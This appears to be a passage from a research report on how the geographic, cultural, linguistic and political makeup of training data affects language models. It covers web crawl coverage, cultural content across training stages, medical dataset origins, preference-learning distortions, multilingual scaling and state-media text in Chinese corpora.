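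Common Crawl's archive is also a sample, and changes in the crawl can look like changes in the web. In Common Crawl's own statistics, addresses ending in .uk fell from 1.75% of pages in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024, which surely reflects changes in the crawl rather than in the British web. The statistics also group web domains by continent. In 2026, Europe had 29.70%, Asia 8.89% and Africa 0.61%. North America had only 1.59%, because American sites mostly use addresses such as .com, which cannot be assigned to a continent. African companies use .com too, so Africa's true share is probably higher, but it would have to be about thirty times higher to match the continent's share of the world's population.

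Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses for it to visit. This can help where the crawler missed existing pages, but people in many poorer countries put less online in the first place. The World Bank points to patchy coverage, slow and expensive connections, and low ownership of phones and computers as reasons.

### The culture funnel

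Counting text by language does not show whether the text is about its speakers' lives. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, tried to measure this directly in *The Culture Funnel*. Most attempts to make a model fit a culture work on the finished model, for example through prompts, and assume that it already has the knowledge. Sahu and colleagues instead asked how much cultural material the training data contain.

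One study used a language model, Command A, to tag 5.6 million items from ten public datasets by topic, task, place and cultural content. An item counted as cultural if it involved traditions, values, social behaviour or stereotypes, or if it merely mentioned something local, such as a wedding budget in rupees. A request for a formal email to a boss in Korea counted, but a request for facts about Mount Everest did not. Being written in French or Hindi did not alone make an item cultural.

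| Stage of training | Dataset | Items tagged | Cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Instructions | Dolci Instruct | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| Preferences | UltraFeedback | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 110,000 | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the cultural share of the data, though the share is larger in the preference data than in the instruction data. They attribute the drop mainly to topics, since post-training concentrates on mathematics, code and science. Based on their topic figures, about 35% of the instruction items would be cultural if every topic had kept its pretraining rate, so the change of topics explains a little over half of the fall from 65% to 12%. The rest happened within topics, with the cultural share falling from 88% to 49% in the humanities and from 30% to 6% in medicine.

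Some of that remaining fall may come from the method. The tagger processed whole web documents but only the user's side of post-training items, and a long document has more chances to mention something local. The web sample also had 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so English made up a much smaller share than it does on the real web. The cultural share rose as the first languages were added to English, so an ordinary English-heavy corpus would probably have started below 65%. The instruction sample, however, excluded some code and tool-use data, which would have made the fall look smaller. These choices are unlikely to explain the near absence of cultural content from reasoning data, but they make the exact size of the overall fall unreliable.

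Post-training data can also include a lot of cultural content. Volunteers around the world wrote prompts in their own languages for the Aya Dataset, an instruction dataset, and 68% of it had cultural content. However, it is much smaller than the datasets developers usually rely on.

Adding languages to each dataset, in order from largest to smallest, kept increasing the number of places mentioned, but the share of cultural content levelled off. A maths problem translated into Thai adds no cultural content. Text written by Thai speakers adds Thai places, but it also includes many software manuals and product pages, as English text does.

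The data in a language is also unevenly spread across the countries where it is spoken. Among the cultural items in Spanish for which the tagger identified a place, 31.5% concerned Spain and 13.5% concerned Mexico, which has more than twice as many people. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of which countries language datasets represent, therefore does not assign a dataset in Spanish, Arabic or English to a country without further evidence. Chinese is a partial exception, with 89.2% of its records linked to China. India was the most common place in Sahu and colleagues' web sample, perhaps partly because the languages sampled had equal quotas and many of them are spoken in India.

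People agreed more closely when tagging place than when tagging culture. Three people independently tagged a subset in each of several languages, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most scores for place were between 0.7 and 0.95. Scores for culture ran from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, which is poor by the usual standards. The model agreed with the human majority about as well as the humans agreed with each other, except in traditional Chinese, where it scored 0.11. These scores cover seven cultural categories, but the headline figures depend only on whether an item is cultural at all. People may agree better on that question, though the study does not report their agreement on it.

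The team then tested whether the tags could improve a model. In one experiment, they took Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model that was already post-trained, and trained it further on only the 15% of a translated instruction dataset tagged as cultural. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, but fell by 5 points in mathematics.

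The other experiment in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) started from the base model, kept all the instruction data and attached the tags to the examples. Compared with the same training without tags, accuracy rose by 8 points on NormAd and 6 on BBQ, a test of stereotyping, but fell by 1 point on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday life in different countries. Cohere Labs' summary of the paper lists the gains but not the fall. The pattern would make sense if tags help a model use what it has learned about social norms but cannot supply facts missing from the data. However, the examples also carried tags for topic, task and language, so the gains may not come from the cultural tags.

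### Whose patients

Medical datasets are easier to trace to a country because hospitals have known locations. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) examined two random samples of 300 clinical AI papers published in 2019. Of these, 505 papers named the country their data came from. The United States supplied 40.8% of the databases and China 13.7%, together just over half.

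Those figures match the paper's own tables, but they are rough. The American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the reviewers may have labelled the two samples differently. One sample also lists four databases as North Korean that are almost certainly South Korean. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the United States came first and China second in both samples.

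When Celi and colleagues counted authors, the order reversed, with 24.0% at institutions in China and 18.4% at American ones. One would expect this if many researchers abroad used American patients' records, some of which, such as the MIMIC-III hospital database, are open to them. The reversal is some of the better evidence for the asymmetry that Schuerger and colleagues describe, although Chinese papers may simply list more authors.

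*Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Maru, Matthias and colleagues, 2024) counted AI and machine learning studies in the US government's trial registry that started between 2010 and 2023. Of 3,106 studies, 75.3% took place in high-income countries, 21.7% in upper-middle-income countries, 2.8% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.1%, or three studies, in low-income countries. The United States had 677 and China 550. Registered studies often test a system rather than supply its training data, so the count shows where medical AI is tried out. Registration is also voluntary for many studies outside the United States.

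Only 47 of the 3,106 descriptions mentioned external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place that did not supply its training data. Nine of those 47 studies included a country outside the high-income group, and six of the nine were in China. Some teams may have validated their models without saying so in the registry, but most of these systems have no public record of anyone checking whether they work elsewhere.

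National totals hide gaps within countries. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites a review of 56 deep-learning studies in which 34 American states supplied no patients. The validation study used brain scans from 44 states, so broader samples are possible. Ethnic representation is often impossible to check. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that about 84% of studies worldwide did not report ethnicity, compared with 44% of American ones.

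*Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* (Mohideen, Prakash and Priyadharshini, 2026) compares ten major collections of breast X-rays. Britain, Portugal and the United States have two each, and Sweden, China, Vietnam and India have one each. None comes from Africa or Latin America. One of the American collections is a re-edited version of the other, so a developer looking for data will find fewer distinct groups of patients than datasets.

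Large genetic studies are skewed by ancestry as well as by country. Most participants have European ancestry, and people of African ancestry are a small minority even though they are the most genetically diverse. Data from people of Chinese ancestry abroad can partly make up for the genetic data that China keeps within its borders. It is a poor substitute where a genetic variant is common only in one region, or where diet and medical care affect who falls ill.

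### Restricted but well represented

China has some of the strictest rules on exporting health data, yet it ranks second in two of these counts. It ranks first in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, with about 32% of studies (including Taiwan and Hong Kong), compared with about 18% for the United States. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a 2026 review of medical AI in clinical use, also ranks China first. This suggests that export barriers don't keep a country's population out of medical AI.

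The simplest explanation is that these reviews count where the patients are, not who can use their records. A Shanghai team can publish in English about a model trained on local patients without sending any scans abroad, so the counts don't show whether export rules kept foreign developers out. American records are often closed too, and only 16% of the models in *Gender and racial bias unveiled* used accessible open data registries. Some Chinese data are open, including the mammography set of 1,775 patients.

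Timing also weakens the contrast. Celi and colleagues' papers date from 2019, two years before China's Personal Information Protection Law, so they cannot show the law's effects. The trial registry is more informative, because 63% of its AI studies began between 2021 and 2023, but it does not record whether any data crossed a border.

China also looks less well represented per person. It has about a sixth of the world's people but 13.7% of the databases. In the trial registry, the United States has roughly five times as many AI studies per person as China, and Taiwan, with 111 studies, has about twelve times as many. But Chinese patients are well represented compared with Indian patients. India has about as many people as China and had 23 studies.

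In the poorest countries, a lack of infrastructure usually limits data sharing more than export laws do. Celi and colleagues cite research finding that 172 countries, with about 3.5 billion people, have no public collection of eye images. They argue that poorly served regions need storage and computing before they can contribute much data. They see external validation as a quicker remedy, because a hospital needs far fewer patients to test a foreign model than to train its own. The hospital would still need digital records and someone to check the model's answers against them.

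## How a group's share of the data changes what a model learns

A lopsided corpus is a problem only if a model does worse for the groups it has learned less about. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the mix of data, retraining the model and comparing the results. Both theory and experiments suggest that a group's share of the data matters a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

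### A formula for a group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error that a model makes on members of a group *g*:

error ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

In this formula, n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own records increase, the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and δ stays the same. The constants σ² and τ² set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how quickly those terms shrink.

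The group's own records get a separate term because only part of what a model has to learn is the same for everyone. Suppose the risk of stroke rises with blood pressure at the same rate in two countries, but from different starting levels. The model can use records from both countries to estimate the rate, but it can learn each country's starting level only from that country's records.

The following example applies the formula with σ² = τ² = 1, p = q = ½, δ = 0.05 and n = one million.

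| Group's own records | First term | Second term | δ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| 500,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

Increasing a group's records from 100 to 10,000 cuts its error by more than half, while increasing them from 10,000 to 500,000 makes little difference. Records about other groups are a poor substitute when a group has few of its own. Adding 100 records from the smallest group would lower its error by 0.029, about a hundred times the 0.0003 reduction from adding a million records about other groups.

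Even a developer who cares only about the average error should therefore oversample small groups. With these constants, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data, because the last records from the majority reduce the error very little.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five real datasets, and the constants varied widely. In one dataset, a model classified photos of animals and vehicles by whether the subject moves by air or by land. The exponent p was close to ½ for both groups, and photos from one group hardly helped with the other. In another, a model predicted star ratings from book reviews, and p was only 0.07 for history books and 0.02 for fantasy. With p at 0.07, a hundred times as many records would shrink the first term by less than 30%, compared with 90% in the worked example. Rolf and colleagues also warn that different constants can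 fit the same results, so the formula is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to the error of any particular group.

### The error that more data cannot remove

The formula extends one in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018). The paper explains δ as the sum of two kinds of error. One is bias, which arises when the model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. A straight line cannot follow a curve, however many data points it is fitted to, but a developer can reduce this error by switching to a more flexible model.

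The other source of error is noise, the variation in outcomes that the recorded variables cannot predict. Two intensive-care patients may have identical charts, yet one dies and the other recovers because of something missing from the charts. Reducing this error requires measuring something new, because more charts of the same kind would omit the same information.

Noise can be higher for one group than for another. If the clinics that serve a poor region run fewer tests, each record from the region contains less information, so even the best possible model has a higher error there. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, equalising their errors requires either extra information or a loss of accuracy. Such a region would benefit more from a laboratory to run the missing tests than from a law that released all its records.

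In practice, it is hard to tell how much of a gap is due to δ because, as Chen and colleagues note, the terms that depend on data usually dominate at realistic sample sizes. They found that accuracy in predicting the deaths of cancer patients in intensive care varied by as much as 20% between groups. A developer who sees such a gap may not know whether to collect data from more patients or use better tests.

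The formula also does not account for mistakes in the labels. If annotators consistently mislabel a group's records in the same way, adding more of those records teaches the model to repeat the mistake, even though the model's measured error still falls.

### When a group's share makes no difference

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against a simple link between a group's share of the data and accuracy. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 11 datasets of equal size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and repeated this for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, skin images and online comments into groups.

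The effect of a group's share of the fine-tuning data ranged from none to substantial. A model that read chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data included none of them or only them. But a model that examined skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been fine-tuned without them. Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from a larger share: that the group was rare in the earlier training data, that the model had started out bad at it, or that its mix of diagnoses was unusual.

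Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of a group's share of the data depends on how far apart the groups lie inside the model. A model turns each image into a long list of numbers, and images it treats as similar get similar lists. If sick lungs get similar lists whatever the patient's age, a rule learned from younger patients also works for older ones. If the lists for images from two clinics are far apart, the model needs examples from both. The researchers proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained, and in their experiments the distance between groups correlated with the effect of their share.

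This weakens the second half of the four-step claim, but less than it first appears to, because the older patients were absent only from the fine-tuning data. The starting model had trained on a random sample of the same collection, which included them. A population missing from every stage of training is worse off, and the formula's first term would apply to it in full.

More data can even make a model worse. Rolf and colleagues trained a model on 16,965 skin images, of which 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. When they left that study out, the model's score on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This may be partly because cancer was more common in the other studies, so the extra benign images led the model to underestimate how likely cancer was.

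### When raters disagree

In the data discussed so far, each record has a correct answer. Post-training also uses people's preferences between answers. When a model learns from these preferences, a small group can have much less influence than its share of the raters would suggest.

Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y. The usual way to fit a reward model, the Bradley-Terry method, scores each answer so that the odds of a rater preferring X equal *e* raised to the power of X's score minus Y's. The odds here are 9 to 1, so the scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. At this point the reward model reflects the split accurately.

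The distortion comes when the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores. The developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, weighted by a number β. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the form of the best solution. If two answers were equally likely at the start, the chatbot's odds of giving X are 9^(1/β). When β is ½, the odds are 81 to 1, so the chatbot gives X about 99% of the time.

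| Raters who prefer X | β = 1 | β = ½ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end of that range, a 51% majority is enough to make the other answer nearly disappear.

The starting odds multiply this effect. If pretraining has already made X nine times as likely as Y, a β of ½ produces odds of 729 to 1. When the text and the raters come from the same few countries, their imbalances therefore compound. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the starting model passes on its bias in this way even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

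A reward model usually can't represent people's differing preferences perfectly, because it gives each answer one score without information about who is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". In their hypothetical example, a company asks students to rate a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, so poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

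Comparisons between answers show how many people prefer each one, but not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose 80% of students are well off, and mentioning a grant makes an answer one point less useful to each of them but ten points more useful to each poorer student. Mentioning the grant would raise usefulness by an average of 1.2 points per student, but the answer that mentions it would lose four out of five comparisons.

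Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives on average. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the raters see, and even adding near-copies of one answer can change it. The alternatives usually come from the model itself, so if it was trained mostly on American text, the raters will probably be comparing mostly American answers.

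*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 proof that no single reward model can serve diverse groups of raters equitably. That problem would remain even if β were 1. A developer would need several reward models, or one that takes the user's situation into account.

It is less certain how far this happens in real chatbots, because the formula describes a model that has reached the best possible solution, and training often stops earlier. Some sharpening is also desirable. If 90% of raters pick the correct sum, a chatbot should give it every time. In one widely used set of ratings, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. But variety does suffer. When Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model in the standard way and asked it for stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept using the same name,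 gender and family relationship.

Both teams propose changing the penalty so that it rewards variety. Xiao and colleagues' version brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences. Slocum and colleagues' version can in principle reproduce the raters' split exactly, but quality fell as the models approached it, and a compromise between the two worked best. Even an exact match would not help everyone. A Kenyan who asks about income tax needs Kenyan rules every time, so a chatbot that gives them in one reply out of ten is little use.

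### Changing the raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who does the rating. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group.

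On emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. On toxicity, models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those tuned on men's. The amount of data was equal, so the differences must come from who gave the ratings. A higher score does not mean that a model suits more people, though. Black participants had rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, which suggests that the groups had different standards.

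Technical choices mattered more. When raters disagreed about an answer, keeping all their ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than replacing them with the majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote before training, which removes the minority's view from the reward model's training data.

In the experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues also found that the training method affects how much a model exaggerates an imbalance between groups. Together, the two experiments suggest that recruiting more varied raters will achieve little if the next step averages out the differences in their ratings.

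### Many languages in one model

Researchers have varied training data most thoroughly by language. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on text in more than 400 languages, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

Their formula has much the same structure as Rolf and colleagues'. A model's skill in a language depends on the model's size and on the amount of text in that language plus a discounted amount for text in others. The discount varies by language, so Spanish text may count for a lot towards Catalan and little towards Korean.

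The formula also accounts for repetition. Developers who run out of text in a language can train on the same pages several times, but each pass adds less. If a language has U tokens of text, repeated training on them can never be worth more than U × (1 + 1/λ) tokens, where λ measures how quickly the benefit fades. With a λ of ½, for example, endless repetition would be worth three times the original text. This limit already affects widely spoken languages such as Hindi. The collection used had less than 0.3% as much text in Hindi as in English, and further training on the Hindi text brought visibly smaller benefits.

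To measure how much one language helps a model learn another, Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained on an equal mix of two. A two-language model must train on 84 billion tokens to get 42 billion in the language of interest. If it matches a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone before it reaches 84 billion, the second language has helped.

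English helped other languages most often, ranking among the five most useful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Related pairs such as Swedish and Norwegian also did well. But on average, paired languages interfered with each other even when they shared a script, and interfered more when they did not. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. Outside closely related pairs, whether one language helps another does little to predict whether the second helps the first. Most of the scores are estimates, since the team measured 80 pairs directly and inferred the others from related signals.

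The interference happens partly because a model has limited capacity, so each added language leaves less room for the rest. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality." Longpre and colleagues found the curse to be mild. They calculated that a developer who wants four times as many languages, with no loss in the existing ones, needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which takes about 3.8 times the computing power. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, because training on the others also helps.

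Crowding-out therefore depends largely on how much the developer chooses to spend. But the calculation assumes that a model is trained on equal amounts of every language, and real training data are far from that. A lower loss in a language also doesn't mean that the model has learned more about its speakers' lives.

A government or university that wants a model for its own language can fine-tune an existing multilingual model or train one from scratch. Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better below about 144 billion training tokens, and training from scratch works better above about 283 billion. Most small languages have far less text than that, so their speakers will usually depend on a model that learned mainly from other people's languages and keeps whatever assumptions it picked up from them.

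### How post-training widens a gap while helping everyone

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares nine versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, before and after post-training. These models are now old, but few commercial developers let outsiders make this comparison.

One test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and each model had to guess the word from their conversation. Before post-training, the models did about equally badly on all three varieties, guessing 5% to 8% of the words correctly. Fine-tuning one Mistral model on example dialogues raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the largest gap between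 dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

Indian and Nigerian speakers gained from post-training, but less than American speakers did. Whether this counts as serving them worse depends on whether they are compared with their own earlier situation or with Americans. A Nigerian user who had no such tool before is better off, but one who competes with Americans for online work may not be.

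Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' opinions with survey answers from seven countries. Post-training moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia.

In other languages the results were mixed, and the training data may explain why. Tülu, a model intended for English, improved at answering questions in most of the nine languages tested. Ryan and colleagues ran a language detector on its fine-tuning data and found that 13.1% of the examples were not in English. Many came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Zephyr, a model trained on a dataset that was 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. Every model got worse in Bengali. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none.

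The data could plausibly explain the behaviour, but this is only a correlation, and the models also differ in their base model, training method and source of feedback. Retraining Tülu without the non-English examples in its data would be a better test.

Pretraining data is harder to trace this way because the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral did not release theirs. With an open model family such as Olmo, researchers can count how often the corpus mentions a Nigerian dish alongside Nigeria, then check how often the dish appears in the model's answers to requests for a Nigerian meal. A correlation would not prove that frequency was the cause, because a popular dish appears in more text and is also more often the right answer. To test this, researchers would have to remove some of the mentions and retrain the model, as Longpre and colleagues did with whole languages.

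### Adding the missing text

Tülu's accidental 13% suggests that a modest amount of text in other languages can improve a model noticeably. The study of six languages described earlier found a much smaller gain, about 1.6%, from further training on local text. But Tülu had to find answers in a passage, whereas the other model had to predict how people in a country would answer questions about values. A model trained on text in a language probably learns to read the language sooner than it learns what its speakers believe.

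Translation is the cheapest way to produce more text in a small language, but the translated text keeps the subject matter of the original. A model trained on a Hausa translation of a leaflet about American health insurance learns Hausa vocabulary, but the information is still about American insurance. Translated tests can hide this problem. Belebele, one of the two language tests that Ryan and colleagues used, has questions about the same passages in 122 language varieties. A high score in Swahili shows that a model can read Swahili, but not that it knows anything about Kenya or Tanzania.

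Training on text or feedback from another AI model raises a similar concern. For three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues studied, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people. A reward model trained on such preferences gave higher scores to a chatbot claiming to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one claiming to come from the Middle East or Africa. On 554 opinionated questions about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries less favourably than the United States. This bias may come from GPT-4, but Christian and colleagues found that reward models also inherit preferences from their base model. The bias did not seem to reach the chatbot that the reward model helped to train, so a biased training signal does not necessarily produce an equally biased product.

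Asking people to write new text costs more, but it captures what they want to talk about, as it did with volunteers' prompts in the Aya Dataset. Sahu and colleagues tagged real chatbot conversations and found cultural material in 24% of them, about twice the share in the standard instruction data. Developers were therefore training for a narrower range of requests than their users made.

Federated learning is an option when text exists but cannot leave its owner. In *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models*, Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2024) simulated organisations that held French, Italian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian text and jointly trained a 250-million-parameter model without pooling their data. Their system shares most of the model across all participants and lets each group adapt the last layers. It outperformed ordinary federated learning and came close to models that each participant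 trained alone on its own text. This is a modest result, since a participant could have had the same quality without cooperating. The benefit would be larger for an organisation with too little text to train a model alone.

### From small models to the largest ones

Experiments that change the data give better evidence of cause than any count of what a corpus contains. They show that the mix of data, languages and raters affects what a model does, at least in models small enough for a university or research team to train many times. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers have not published comparable experiments.

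Some of these effects should shrink as models get larger. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, larger models lost less performance from sharing their capacity among languages. Their formula also predicted their largest models' results well from those of smaller models, which earlier multilingual formulas had failed to do. But their largest models had 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies that build larger models can check whether the pattern continues.

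Other effects have no obvious reason to shrink as models grow. A larger model can learn more from each page, but it cannot learn a clinic's opening hours or a village's marriage customs if nobody wrote them down. The arithmetic of pooled preferences depends on β, the starting odds and who the raters are, not on the model's size.

Precise forecasts of how much data a model needs from each group are unreliable even at small scale. Rolf and colleagues tried using a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to decide what share of a larger dataset each genre should supply. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a dataset eight times as large ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A developer that wants to know how much Hausa text or how many Indonesian raters its next model needs will probably have to add some and measure the result.

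## How state-controlled media reach models through training data

Governments can change what models learn by controlling what people write and publish. Yang and Roberts call this the "authoritarian data problem". When repression leads citizens to write less, state text takes the place of their writing, and models trained on the country's language learn from the resulting mix. Researchers have traced this process from government scripts to a training corpus and then to the answers of commercial chatbots.

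### A problem for censors too

Authoritarian governments face the same shortage when they build their own AI. A censorship program learns from examples of posts that censors would delete. If people are afraid to criticise the government, the program has few examples to learn from. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that this puts a basic limit on automated repression.

To test the idea, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). In the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports that AI censorship became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. Accuracy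 fell more in crises, when people reveal what they really think. More data did not easily fix the problem, presumably because more posts from the same frightened users have the same gaps.

Data from freer countries did help censors, who can train models on posts from X and Facebook, where people criticise governments openly. The benefit is limited because Weibo and WeChat users often use coded language that may look quite different from political talk on Western platforms, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. Still, the exchange favours censors, because their developers can collect frank posts from abroad, while developers abroad collect Chinese text with many of the frank posts missing.

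### Official wording in a Chinese corpus

How much state-controlled media reaches a model depends on the language. English speakers live under many governments, but more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, according to Yang. Most Chinese text therefore comes from people who write under censorship.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how much of that text repeats the state's own words. The paper reports six studies, the first five about China. The researchers began with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripts or selects. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

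In the first study, the team searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, the web corpus that Sahu and colleagues also sampled, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. The rate was much higher for pages that named political leaders or institutions, and reached 24% for pages about full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

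Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would leave most of the matches in place. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full, so the count mainly measures how far official phrasing has spread.

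Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. That ratio identifies the matches by copied text but the Wikipedia documents by web address. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to one, which is still large. Baidu Baike has about twenty times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia, but they found that all of Baidu's sites together supplied only about two and a half times as many documents to CulturaX as Chinese Wikipedia did.

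Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so in the second study the team looked for traces of state media in the models themselves. A model trained on many copies of a phrase can often complete it from memory. The team picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and as many typical of other Chinese web pages, gave models the first half of each, and counted near-exact completions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

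Many of the state phrases are slogans that appear all over the Chinese internet, so a model that completes one may have learned it from somewhere other than state media, such as a factory's website. The team therefore also tested models on three-sentence passages picked at random from widely reprinted scripted articles, and models reproduced some of those as well.

When the team repeated the phrase test on 2026 models, completion rates were much higher. Part of the rise may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team's description of the new test, the team told only the newer models to continue the text without comment.

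### Adding state text to a model

In the third study, the team tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued pretraining separate copies of a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics, or ordinary web pages that did not match state media. Each copy then received the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China's politics.

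GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version of the model trained without extra Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave Chinese answers that were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

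Of the six studies, only this one shows that adding state text causes a change in a model. Because the unscripted news covered similar topics, the experiment also suggests that the scripting itself adds to the effect. But the model was trained on thousands of state articles in a row at the end of its pretraining, and the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most. In CulturaX, such text is scattered among about sixty times as many other Chinese documents, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a commercial model.

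The slant also spread to other languages, and it was stronger in those that share more tokens with the mainland's simplified Chinese. Traditional Chinese showed the most slant, followed by Japanese and then Korean. People in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters, so news scripted for mainland readers could affect the answers they receive.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state media in this way, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other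 subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

The team then used AI judges to test more models. The Chinese answer won 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o. It won 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Greater capability did not reduce the slant in these models. Chinese answers were often more favorable to Russia and North Korea too, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

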